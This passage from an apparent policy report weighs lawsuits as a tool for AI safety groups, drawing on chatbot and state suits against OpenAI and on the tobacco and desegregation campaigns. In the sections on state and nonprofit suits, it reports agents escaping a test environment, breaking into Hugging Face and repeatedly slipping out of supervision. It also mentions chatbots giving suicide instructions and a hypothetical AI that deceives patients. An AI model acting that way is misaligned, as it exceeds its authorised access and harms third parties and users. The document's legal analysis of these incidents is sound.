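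The lawsuits and their publicity probably caused most of the same-day changes. No regulator had acted against Character.AI by October 2024. The company may already have had the new settings ready, but it is hard to see why else it would have chosen that day. OpenAI promised parental controls a week after the Raines sued, before the FTC ordered it to answer any questions. But 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies about children's safety the day before the suit, so OpenAI already had reason to worry.

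Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors was the most costly change and the hardest to explain with the suits alone. It came a year after Garcia filed and within weeks of the new California law, and the company cited questions from regulators and the press. But the suits had helped create that pressure. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified at the Senate hearing, and an FTC commissioner opened his statement on the agency's orders with Adam's story. The Center credits Garcia's case with chatbot bills in seven states in 2025. That seems too generous, since legislators had worried for years about what social media did to children, and the Center helped run the publicity.

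None of these changes slowed the development of more capable models. They mostly concerned teenagers' accounts, which a company can restrict without falling behind its competitors. Product liability is also poorly suited to the accidents safety groups fear most, because it generally covers products that a company has put on the market. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, using a model the company had not sold.

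### When a state sues

An attorney general can act on incidents like that without finding an injured customer. Florida's James Uthmeier was the first attorney general to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety, on 1 June 2026. His main accusations, according to the privacy group EPIC's summary, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), are that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice, helped users plan killings and gave instructions to children considering suicide. His ten claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

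Consumer-protection law makes the state's case easier to prove than a family's. Uthmeier has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead a reasonable person, but not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida can collect up to $10,000 per violation. With millions of ChatGPT users in the state, the total could be large, depending on what the judge counts as one violation. He also wants damages, the surrender of profits and an order restricting the collection of data from children under 13.

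In his *Complaint* (2026), Florida Attorney General Uthmeier also sued Altman personally and expressly gave up any claim under federal law. This helps keep the case in the state court where he filed it. A company can usually move a case to federal court only if it involves federal law or the parties come from different states, and a state government does not count as coming from any state. By mid-November, the court had not yet ruled on his September request for an order against unsupervised model development.

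Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Each sued in its own courts, but they used the same lawyers and their complaints share long passages. Most of their claims concern children and misleading statements about safety. The states also cite OpenAI's broken pledge of computing power for safety research, as Bernard and Hendrix describe. Nobody could sue to enforce that pledge, but a state can use the broken promise as evidence that the company misled the public. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

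California's suit, filed on 16 November, comes closest to the concerns of safety groups. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper supervision. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. A company spokesman replied that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had found (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

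Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, the rule against seriously and unreasonably interfering with the public's rights. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's response is due in mid-December at the earliest.

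The nuisance claim could do more than any other claim in these cases, because a judge who finds a nuisance can order the defendant to remove the danger before it hurts anyone else. But judges disagree about how much nuisance law covers. California's courts held paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses, and the companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Two years later Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Bonta may have an easier argument than either state had, since he is complaining about what OpenAI did with its own computers. He will still have to convince a judge that the danger to everyone else is real and continuing. His examples are power grids, hospitals and banks (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*), but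 none of the incidents he describes seriously damaged any of them.

Safety groups cannot direct a state's lawsuit, and the state may drop it after an election. They also cannot enforce SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under it. They can give evidence to the state's lawyers, but the state may not obtain secret documents quickly. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoena power, but he complains that OpenAI sent him little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

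### A nonprofit that sued in its own name

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco's state court over the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026), seven weeks before California sued. It argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. Only the owner or leaseholder of a computer can sue directly under that law, and Hugging Face has not done so. LASST therefore sued under the state's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff that has itself been injured sue over a business's breach of another law.

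LASST claims it was injured because its staff took dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). After the mifepristone ruling, a federal judge would probably find that injury insufficient and dismiss the case, so it was essential to sue in state court.

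California law also helps LASST because, since January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, as the computer crime law requires. Its best evidence is the timing of events. Agents took control of a software tool inside the test environment on 26 June. OpenAI shut the tool down on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. But a judge could reasonably see this as carelessness rather than knowledge.

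LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. OpenAI already has to obey the law, but after such an order a judge could punish any later break-in as contempt of court, without a new lawsuit. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Whatever the outcome, LASST has found a claim that covers AI agents escaping human control, though only after they have broken into someone's system.

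### Asking a judge to stop an uncertain technology

Courts have occasionally stopped a new technology before anyone knew whether it was dangerous. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, approved a University of California experiment that involved spraying a potato field with a common bacterium. Scientists had removed one of its genes so that it would no longer help frost to form. Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, sued with his group, the Foundation on Economic Trends.

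They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. So they only had to prove that NIH had not studied the question properly, not that the bacteria were dangerous. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the experiment and stopped NIH from approving any others like it. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court kept the block on the potato test, because NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread, but lifted the wider ban.

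The suit delayed the spraying and led to a more careful review. When the university sprayed the potatoes in April 1987, nearly three years late, its scientists found no harm to the environment.

An AI safety group would have trouble repeating this. NIH had approved and paid for the work, whereas AI developers train models with their own money and need no federal permit. The environmental law could apply to a data center on federal land, but the judge would examine the center's effects on air and water, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies' environmental studies. If Congress required licenses for frontier models, *Heckler* would become much more useful, because a group could challenge a license that an agency granted without proper review.

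Tam Hunt, an AI safety advocate in Hawaii, sued OpenAI directly in 2025. He asked a federal court to stop the company from offering its products in the state until it put safety measures in place. In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that AI could disrupt many of Hawaii's professional jobs within five to seven years and misuse its language and culture. Judges tend to see such statewide, mostly future harms as a matter for legislators.

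The judge dismissed the case for lack of standing that September, without a hearing. According to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Hunt could rewrite his claims about nuisance and product safety, but not the one under Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which obliges the state to protect natural resources for its people. A year later Florida's attorney general asked for something at least as drastic, and OpenAI cannot have that request dismissed by arguing that he was not personally harmed. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November 2026 chose a California court and a law under which lost staff time might count as an injury, so they start in a better position than Hunt did.

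### Should courts make AI policy?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that lawsuits are a sensible way to control a dangerous technology. He says developers take too much risk because other people would bear most of the harm. Ordinary negligence law does little about this, because the victim has to name a precaution the company should have taken, and nobody yet knows which precautions would keep a very capable model under control. Weil wants courts to treat the training and release of frontier models as they treat blasting with explosives, so that the company would pay for the harm it caused, however careful it had been.

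Even then, nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that kills the plaintiffs or bankrupts the company. Weil proposes large punitive damages for smaller accidents that show how a much worse one could happen. One of his examples is an AI system that runs a drug trial and recruits patients by deceiving them.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that releasing a model has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected toll is 800 deaths, or $8 billion at $10 million a life. Suppose the same fault also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a smaller accident that a court can deal with. If the company expects to pay $80 billion for that accident, its expected cost when deciding whether to release the model is also $8 billion, and it will presumably take more care.

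Dean Ball, a policy writer who advised the White House on AI in 2025, thinks that relying on lawsuits would leave judges and juries to write the safety standards for AI. They would do this case by case, without training in the subject and with a grieving family in the courtroom, and the fifty states could reach different answers. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposed that private bodies, licensed and supervised by the government, certify developers that volunteer. In return, certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with the models.

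Weil answers part of this well. If a company must pay whether or not it was careful, the jury doesn't have to decide what careful AI engineering looks like, and the company's own engineers choose the precautions. But the jury would still have to estimate the chance of extinction, and a small error would greatly change the award. If the chance in the example were one in a million, the award would be $800 billion. The Supreme Court has also ruled that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Under that limit, an accident that did $100 million of damage would support an award of about $900 million, roughly a ninetieth of what the example requires. Legislators could authorise larger awards, though the Court might still strike them down.

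Ball's objection applies more strongly to the law as it stands than to Weil's proposal. In the chatbot cases a jury may have to decide whether OpenAI could have designed ChatGPT more safely, and nine states are now pursuing overlapping claims in their own courts. But so far the companies have written the new standards themselves, and no judge ordered Character.AI or OpenAI to add parental controls. The threat of a verdict pressed the companies to act, much as it does in private bargaining, and they chose the changes that cost them least.

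Ball's alternative depends on certifiers that developers could not capture or shop around among, and on a law that did not exist at the time of the Hugging Face attack. Until such a law exists, a safety group that rejects lawsuits because juries are poor regulators is mostly choosing to leave the decisions to the developers. Weil's plan also has a gap, because it needs an injured party willing to sue. Hugging Face suffered the kind of warning accident that should interest Weil, but it has not sued.

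### Comparing the routes

Charity law, which Musk used against OpenAI, is another possible basis for a claim, but it concerns a nonprofit's purposes and assets more than model safety.

| Route | Who may sue | What they must prove | What a court can order | How far it reaches catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal suit over a future catastrophe | Someone facing an imminent injury or a substantial risk of one | The injury, and a law that the company is breaking | An injunction | Directly, but cases usually fail on standing |
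| Product liability and wrongful death | Injured people and close relatives | A dangerous design, missing warning or carelessness that caused the injury | Damages, and occasionally design changes | Very little, because it mostly covers past harm from released products |
| State consumer-protection suit | An attorney general | Misleading or unfair business conduct | Penalties, repayment and an injunction | Further, where a company has made false claims about safety or testing |
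| Public nuisance | Governments, and private people with a special injury | A serious and unreasonable interference with the public | Removal of the danger | Potentially a long way, but no court has yet decided |
| Computer crime law | The computer's owner, or perhaps a nonprofit through California's unfair competition law | Knowing access without permission | Damages for the owner, and an order against repetition | Covers agents that escape control, after a break-in |
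| Environmental review | People whom a federal decision affects | That the agency did not study the effects properly | A halt until it does | Only where a federal agency approves or pays for the work |

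## Counting what a lawsuit can win without a verdict: tobacco

Very few lawsuits reach a verdict, so a board considering one needs to know what it could gain before then. The best evidence comes from American cigarette litigation. By the end of 1998 the tobacco companies had promised the fifty states about $246 billion, although no state had won a verdict against them. Smokers and their families had been suing the same companies since 1954 and had collected almost nothing.

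### Forty years of lost cases

Ira Lowe, a factory worker with lung cancer, sued R.J. Reynolds in St. Louis in March 1954 and later dropped the case. Hundreds of smokers and bereaved families brought similar suits over the next four decades. Only about two dozen of these claims reached trial, and no plaintiff won a case that survived appeal until the mid-1990s (Engstrom and Rabin 2021, *Pursuing Public Health Through Litigation*).

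The tobacco companies decided early on that they could not afford to settle even once. By the mid-1950s lung cancer was killing more than 25,000 Americans a year. If one bereaved family in ten had come forward and accepted $100,000 (an invented sum), the companies would have owed another $250 million every year. Spending millions to defeat a single claim was cheap by comparison. The instruction to lawyers in one industry memo was to "refuse to settle any case for any amount". Settling usually saves both sides money, but here a settlement would have cost the companies far more than the plaintiff received, because it would have encouraged other claims.

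The tobacco companies made the cases miserable as well as expensive. A tobacco lawyer, paraphrasing General Patton, wrote that his side had won "by making that other son-of-a-bitch spend all of his" money. The companies' lawyers questioned plaintiffs' former spouses, neighbors and childhood friends. They questioned Rose Cipollone, a smoker from New Jersey, for four days, including about whether she bit her fingernails. Another woman gave up after days of questions about her infertility and her adopted son's suicide. Plaintiffs also needed experts on cancer, epidemiology and advertising. Judges let the companies keep their documents confidential, so each plaintiff's lawyer, usually working alone, had to gather the same evidence again.

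In the first wave of suits, smokers mostly argued that the companies had been careless or had sold goods unfit for use. The companies replied that nobody had proved cigarettes caused cancer, and that smokers had known the risk and chosen to take it. These defenses were hard to reconcile, but juries tended to accept them.

Congress then strengthened the second defense by requiring health warnings on cigarette packs from 1966. *Compromise or Capitulation*, an article on later tobacco legislation, counts the companies as the long-run winners from this apparent victory for public health, because the same law stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, and the companies could point to the warnings in court.

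The second wave came in the 1980s, when lawyers hoped that newer product liability rules would help people who had not been properly warned. Cipollone sued in 1983 and died the next year. In 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000 but found her mostly to blame for her illness. An appeals court overturned the award. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that a 1969 federal law preempted, or displaced, most claims that the companies should have given better warnings. The Court left room for claims of fraud and concealment, but the family's law firm had already spent more than $500,000, not counting its lawyers' time. It dropped the case that November, months before a new trial.

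### Why the states did better

In 1993 insiders began to release tobacco companies' internal documents. Documents from one of them, Kentucky paralegal Merrell Williams, showed that executives knew nicotine was addictive, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *The People vs. Big Tobacco*, a book on the state lawsuits. In April 1994 the heads of the companies swore to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

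Richer lawyers also became interested. In March 1994 about sixty leading plaintiffs' firms, many of which had made fortunes suing asbestos companies, put in $100,000 each to bring *Castano*, a class action on behalf of some 90 million people. They sued over addiction instead of disease, so they didn't have to prove whose cancer cigarettes had caused. A federal appeals court broke up the class in 1996 because the claims fell under the differing laws of many states. Tobacco shares rose sharply after the ruling.

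In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued the tobacco companies to recover what the state had spent on treating poor smokers. The state was a better plaintiff than individual smokers because the companies could not argue that it had knowingly taken the risk, and jurors who blamed smokers had less reason to blame taxpayers. Moore also hired private lawyers for a share of any winnings, so the companies could no longer win simply by driving up the other side's legal costs.

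Nobody knew whether the claim was valid. *Reducing Tobacco Use* records that Mississippi's governor joined the companies in asking the state's highest court to stop the suit, without success. Florida passed a law that removed some of the companies' usual defenses. *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation* (Levy 1997), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, summed up the principle as "the state needs money; the industry has money". That was a fair criticism of Florida's law, but Mississippi and Minnesota had no such law when their judges refused to dismiss the suits in 1995.

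Surviving the motion to dismiss gave the states access to discovery. Minnesota's suit alone produced about 35 million pages of documents. The documents showed that the companies had paid for misleading research, adjusted nicotine levels and targeted teenagers as "replacement" smokers for those who quit or died. By the end of 1997, 41 states had sued, and the industry's legal bills had passed $600 million a year. A Florida jury had awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a former air traffic controller who had lost part of a lung.

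Liggett, which had about 2% of the market, broke with the other tobacco companies and settled in March 1997. It promised the states a quarter of its pre-tax income for 25 years, agreed to label its cigarettes as addictive, and handed over its lawyers' notes from joint defense meetings with its rivals. Because it was small, Liggett had much less to lose from a settlement than Philip Morris did, and it could damage the others by leaving the joint defense.

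### The secret talks

By 1996, the tobacco companies had started secret talks with some attorneys general. Health groups were united in condemning the talks when they became public that summer, according to Bloch, Daynard and Roemer (1998). All three opposed the eventual deal, and one had represented plaintiffs against the industry.

A second round began in secret the following spring. On 3 April 1997 the chief executives of Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds met attorneys general and trial lawyers at a Sheraton hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking group, attended as an adviser to the attorneys general, so he had no authority to speak for the movement. Multinational Monitor reported that colleagues had begged him to stay away. Some advocates thought a health expert should attend because the talks would go ahead anyway, but most thought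 it wrong for any health group to take part, according to Bloch and colleagues.

The negotiators announced a deal on 20 June. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, accept regulation of nicotine by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), obey stricter advertising rules, and pay penalties if teenage smoking did not fall far enough. In return, they wanted Congress to ban class actions against them and punitive damages for their past conduct. Myers called the agreement "the single-most fundamental change in the history of tobacco control".

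Myers had a strong case. The industry had lost only one smoker's suit in about forty years, and no judge in a state's suit over medical costs could have given the FDA new powers. He thought that falling share prices and approaching trials had created an opportunity that might not last. His opponents concluded from the same facts that the movement should keep suing, since the companies were so frightened.

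The opponents wanted different things. Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco who had made thousands of the industry's documents public, distrusted Washington and wanted the companies to go bankrupt. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, thought Congress could pass a good law but wanted much better terms. They chaired an advisory committee at the request of a group of legislators, and it concluded in July that the deal fell far short of sound policy. Koop complained that the deal's supporters should have been carrying "the carrot out further in front of the horse". Activists picketed Myers's office with "wanted" posters accusing him of selling out. Some claimed that his group would make millions from administering the money, and kept claiming it after he promised to refuse any.

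That September, President Clinton declined to accept the deal as written. By then the movement was splitting into two coalitions. ENACT, which Myers's organization set up, included the American Cancer Society and the American Medical Association and was willing to consider some legal protection for the companies. Save Lives, Not Tobacco opposed any protection. It had little money but eventually grew to more than 350 member organizations.

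Senator John McCain's committee approved a bill by 19 votes to 1. It would have raised cigarette taxes by $1.10 a pack and capped the industry's liability at $6.5 billion a year, which was less protection than the companies had negotiated. The companies withdrew their support and spent $40 million on advertisements against the bill. Senators refused to kill an amendment that removed the cap, and they added tax cuts and limits on lawyers' fees to the bill. In June 1998 supporters fell short of the sixty votes needed to end debate, and Republican leaders dropped the bill.

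### Who was right about the deal?

Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who had trained many of the activists, thought the movement had wasted a great opportunity. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he defended Myers and blamed the movement's own leaders for what he called the "killing blows", as quoted in the Publishers Weekly review. A reporter who had covered the events agreed in a Washington Monthly review, *What Were They Smoking* (2001), that compromise had been right, but also listed Myers's mistakes. The main one was that he did not keep other health advocates informed early on, while Glantz was telling them what the talks meant.

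Bloch and colleagues put the blame mainly on Congress and the industry's money, but accepted that the split had done harm. They also pointed out that four states settled on their own during the fight in Congress and won many of the same concessions without giving the industry any immunity. Minnesota, which did best, settled during closing arguments in May 1998, and the companies had to keep a public store of 30 million documents. The early agreements entitled each state to any better terms that later states won. This protected the states that settled first, but made every later concession more expensive for the companies.

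In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement, which did not need Congress.

| Term | Proposal of June 1997 | Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Money over 25 years | $368.5 billion | $206 billion, besides about $40 billion for the four earlier states |
| Protection for the companies | No class actions or punitive damages for past conduct | An end to the states' claims, but smokers could still sue |
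| FDA control of nicotine | Yes | No |
| Teenage smoking | Penalties for missing reduction targets | No targets, but about $1.5 billion for a public education foundation |
| Advertising | Stricter federal rules | No billboards or ads aimed at minors, and fewer sponsorships |
| Approval | An act of Congress | Agreement by each state |

Myers's deal looks better on nearly every line except the second. What the opponents saved there was worth little to smokers for a long time. By January 2007 the companies had paid judgments in only six individual smoking cases. It became more valuable after *Engle*, a Florida class action. The state's supreme court threw out a $145 billion punitive award and broke up the class, but let individual smokers rely on the jury's finding that the companies had hidden the dangers. The companies said they had paid more than $800 million in such cases by October 2018.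 A ban on class actions would probably have prevented those payments.

Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco only in 2009, and the delay may have cost many lives, since smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year. But the FDA has used the power slowly, and fifteen years later it still had not banned menthol cigarettes. Pertschuk seems to have had the better argument about what the deal was worth. It is less clear that a united movement could have passed it, because the companies supported it only while it included liability protections, and many senators from both parties did not want to be seen protecting the companies.

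### What the states gained besides money

The states' use of the $206 billion disappointed nearly everyone in public health. The agreement did not say how they should spend it, and over the next twenty years they put less than 3% of their tobacco revenue into preventing smoking or helping people quit. New York spent $700,000 on sprinklers for a golf course, and North Carolina gave $42 million to tobacco farmers. The agreement probably did more good by raising cigarette prices. The largest companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack on the day it was signed, and teenagers are sensitive to price.

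The documents have been a more lasting gain, and historians and health researchers still use them. The agreement made the companies support lifting nearly all of the confidentiality orders and pay for a public website, and the archive now holds nearly 15 million documents. The states had to bargain for publication because discovery alone would not have achieved it. Earlier plaintiffs had seen company papers, but judges forbade them to share them. Japan Tobacco faced few lawsuits and was not part of the agreement. *Analysis of a Tobacco Vector and Its Actions in China* explains that researchers studying the company's business in China lacked a comparable view of its activities.

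The effect of the publicity is harder to judge. *New York Times* coverage of smoking's health risks rose sharply between Mississippi's suit and the 1998 agreement, and many states raised tobacco taxes or restricted smoking in public places during those years. Engstrom and Rabin argue that lawsuits can draw attention to a problem, expose what a company hid, and make it easier for politicians to act against a powerful industry. But adult smoking had already fallen from about 42% in the 1960s to about 25% before any state settled. Derthick, a political scientist, used the earlier record to argue that ordinary lawmaking had worked reasonably well and respected the constitution more than the lawsuits did. Rabin himself had written in *Tobacco Control Strategies* (2008) that public information, clean-air rules and taxes did more to cut smoking than litigation did. Both views can be right if the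 suits helped to pass some of the taxes and rules, but nobody can say how many.

Between 1954 and 1994 the tobacco companies refused to pay a single plaintiff, but within about two years of Mississippi's filing they were negotiating with several attorneys general. To have leverage, the states needed claims that had survived a motion to dismiss, trial dates close together, and enough money to reach trial. They did not need to be sure of winning. A company can risk one trial, but it is likely to lose at least one of many. If the companies had had an 80% chance of winning each of ten independent trials, their chance of winning all ten would have been about 11%.

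The suits also brought in allies whom health campaigners could not have recruited alone, such as attorneys general from both parties and wealthy trial lawyers. But the states wanted money for their budgets, and the lawyers worked for fees. The sick smokers whose treatment was the basis of the claims received nothing from the states' settlements.

### When losing helps, and when suing hurts

Douglas NeJaime, a law professor, argued in *Winning Through Losing* (2011) that a movement can turn even a defeat in court to its advantage. His main example is *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court upheld Georgia's law against sodomy. Gay rights groups used anger over the ruling to raise money and recruit members, and at least 21 state-level organizations formed before the Court reversed itself in 2003. The groups also fought such laws in the states, and eleven states got rid of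 theirs in that period, eight of them through their own courts. NeJaime cautioned that this strategy depends on having another venue in which to pursue the goal, and that a defeat is much harder to use where voters have already written the opposite rule into a state's constitution.

The tobacco cases support him only partly. Cipollone's lawyers lost, but they uncovered documents that later plaintiffs used. After *Castano* collapsed, lawyers filed similar class actions state by state, and most of those failed too. The early defeats did not produce outrage, because most Americans thought that smokers had brought their illness on themselves. A loss seems to help when the public sympathizes with the loser and an organized group is ready to use the defeat. *The Upside of Losing*, a later essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, similarly describes lawyers who file cases they expect to lose because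 a sympathetic person's defeat can show the public what is wrong with the law.

Catherine Albiston, a law professor and sociologist at Berkeley, answered NeJaime the same year in an essay on the "dark side" of litigation. She examines how suing affects a movement, whatever the court decides. It can narrow a broad cause to what a judge can order and leave the decisions to lawyers. She also discusses the radical flank effect, in which a movement's confrontational groups help or harm its moderate ones. NeJaime, in *The Legal Mobilization Dilemma*, does not discuss that effect but points out that a lawsuit lets one person speak for a whole group and bind its other members. Ziegler (2015), in *Identity Contests*, found something similar among opponents of abortion, whose victories in court strengthened some factions and led members to set aside other goals.

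In the tobacco campaign, the radical flank both helped and hindered a moderate. Glantz wanted to bankrupt the industry, and the lawsuits made bankruptcy seem possible, which gave the companies a reason to deal with a moderate like Myers. The same people then made it nearly impossible for him to get the deal through. Albiston's worry that litigation narrows a movement's goals fits the campaign even better. A campaign against smoking became a claim for medical expenses, which the states settled for money they could spend on other things, including golf courses.

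### How far AI cases resemble tobacco

Some of the conditions that helped the states against the tobacco companies also exist in AI. Nine states are already suing OpenAI, eight of them with the same lawyers. Employees are willing to speak, and Musk's suit against OpenAI has made some of the company's internal messages public. The plaintiffs in the chatbot cases may be even more sympathetic than smokers were, since many jurors will find it hard to blame a teenager. A handful of companies dominate the industry, so one that settled early and opened its files could put pressure on the rest, as Liggett did.

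The biggest difference between tobacco and AI is the number of people already hurt. By 1994 cigarettes had killed millions of Americans, scientists had agreed on the cause for thirty years, and each state could add up its hospital bills. A state suing over the danger of a future AI system has no such costs to claim. The chatbot deaths are terrible, but the companies can pay compensation for them and change their products, as they have begun to do. The tobacco companies could not undo forty years of sales, which is why settling was worth hundreds of billions of dollars to them.

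Disclosure would probably matter less too. Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, so documents that contradicted them did great damage. The heads of several AI companies have said in public that their technology could kill everyone. Discovery is more likely to embarrass a developer over a narrower statement, such as a promise of computing power or a claim to have tested a model properly. The documents may also be out of date, because a developer's test results from three years ago describe a model it no longer sells. A cigarette company's memo from 1970 was still relevant in 1998 because the product had barely changed. A safety group that sues should ask early for the right to publish what it finds, because METR's experience suggests that the developer will otherwise black out the most useful parts.

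None of the settlements stopped the companies from selling cigarettes. The companies could pay by raising prices for customers who found it hard to quit. A developer that agreed to pause could not pass the cost on in the same way, so the tobacco settlements are a much better guide to winning money, documents and marketing rules than to winning a pause.

The 1997 deal is also the closest precedent for proposals, such as Dean Ball's, to protect AI developers from lawsuits if they accept outside certification. Myers was giving up claims over a harm that doctors had measured for decades, while a safety group would be giving up claims over accidents that have not happened yet and whose size nobody can estimate. The group would also depend on Congress to keep both parts of the deal. A group that enters such talks should tell its allies at the start what it will not give up, because much of the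 anger at Myers came from people who learned about the negotiations from the press.

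## Choosing the moment: school desegregation and same-sex marriage

The states that sued the tobacco companies gained a lot from filing at about the same time. Other movements have spread their cases over decades, starting with ones they could probably win and leaving the decisive question until last. Lawyers call this sequencing. They hope that judges who have already taken several small steps will find the next one easier, and that the public will have time to get used to the change. The best-known American examples are the campaigns against school segregation and for same-sex marriage. Neither went to plan, and scholars still disagree about how much the victories in court achieved.

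### Making segregation expensive

In 1896 the Supreme Court let states keep Black and white people apart as long as each group got equal facilities. Southern states enforced segregation but mostly ignored the requirement of equal facilities, and some spent several times as much on each white pupil as on each Black one.

The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) used money from the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation, to hire the lawyer Nathan Margold to plan a legal campaign against segregation. His 1931 report advised against suing school districts one by one for equal funding, because there were thousands of them and a district that lost could return to unequal funding the next year. He suggested attacking segregation as Southern states practised it, with unequal schools and no remedy under state law. The Supreme Court could have accepted that argument without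 overruling its 1896 decision in Plessy v. Ferguson.

Charles Hamilton Houston, who left Howard University's law school to run the campaign in 1935, thought even this went too fast. He started by challenging segregation in graduate and professional schools and the lower pay of Black teachers. Most Southern states had no law school for Black students, so they could hardly claim to provide an equal one. A state that lost would have to admit the student or build a second law school for a handful of people. Few students were involved, all of them adults, so Houston expected less panic among white parents. Judges also knew from experience what a good law school offered.

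The first big win for school desegregation set no precedent outside Maryland. The state's highest court ordered the state university's law school to admit Donald Murray in 1936, and the state never appealed to the US Supreme Court. Tushnet (2004), in *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*, uses the case to show how much control lawyers lose once they have filed. In 1938 the Court took up a similar case. Missouri had offered to pay for Lloyd Gaines to study law in another state, and the Court ruled that Missouri had to educate him within the state if it did so for white students. Missouri hurriedly opened a separate law school, but Gaines disappeared in 1939, before any court could decide whether the new school was equal.

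Heman Sweatt, a mail carrier, applied to the University of Texas law school in 1946, and Texas set up a small Black law school to keep him out. In 1950 the Court compared the two schools and considered qualities that a state could not quickly create, such as the standing of the alumni. Hardly any new school could have passed that test. Thurgood Marshall, who had succeeded Houston, then decided to stop asking for equal schools and attack the segregation of schoolchildren directly.

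Five such cases reached the Supreme Court together as *Brown v. Board of Education*. The justices heard them in 1952 and could not agree. Chief Justice Fred Vinson died in September 1953, and his successor, Earl Warren, persuaded all his colleagues to rule against segregation, which they did in May 1954. The NAACP had spent nineteen years preparing, but it also needed a change of chief justice that it could not have planned.

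Tushnet doubts that the campaign was as orderly as lawyers remember. Few Black families would risk their jobs or safety by suing, so the NAACP could seldom choose ideal plaintiffs. Lawyers in Michigan and Missouri also went ahead on their own with cases against racial covenants (clauses in property deeds that barred sales to Black buyers), although the NAACP thought California was a better place to start. Those early cases did no harm in the end, because the Supreme Court ruled for the Black families in 1948.

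### What *Brown* changed in the schools

The Court left the timetable for school desegregation to a second ruling in 1955. The NAACP had offered to accept a deadline of September 1956, but the justices set no date and told local judges to desegregate schools "with all deliberate speed."

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tracked school desegregation in the eleven states of the old Confederacy. In the 1963–64 school year, 1.2% of Black children there attended a school with any white pupils. By 1972–73, more than 91% did. *Tilting at Windmills* (Rosenberg, 2006) argues that stronger wording from the Court would have made no difference in the first decade after *Brown v. Board of Education*, because Southern legislatures had passed at least 136 new segregation laws by 1957 and most white voters supported them.

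He mainly credits Congress. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the government withhold federal money from schools that discriminated, and a 1965 law greatly increased the money. Federal funds made up 4.6% to 11.1% of Southern states' school budgets in 1963–64, and 12% to 27.8% eight years later. Towns that wanted new factories also had reason to avoid a fight over their schools.

The timing fits this account well up to 1968, but less well afterwards. Four years after the Civil Rights Act, only about a third of Black children in the South attended a school with white pupils. The share passed 80% within another two years, after the Supreme Court demanded plans that worked immediately, and while the Nixon administration was relying more on lawsuits and less on withholding money. The Act also banned discrimination without defining it, so if *Brown* had not made segregation unlawful, a district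 could have claimed that its separate schools complied. Probably neither Congress nor the courts could have desegregated Southern schools alone.

Rosenberg's measure is also generous, because it counts a Black child as desegregated if the school has a single white pupil. The share of Black students in the South who attended majority-white schools peaked at about 42% and has since fallen to 27%, according to the Civil Rights Project's *Black Segregation Matters*.

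### Same-sex marriage, state by state

Gay rights lawyers copied the NAACP's method, but their first major attempt failed in *Bowers*, the 1986 sodomy case. The main legal groups then began meeting twice a year to agree on cases, according to *Fighting Chance*, a study that draws on interviews with 31 lawyers. They turned to state courts and state constitutions because the US Supreme Court cannot review a ruling that rests only on state law. Marriage was not among their aims, since most of them thought it was unwinnable and some did not want it.

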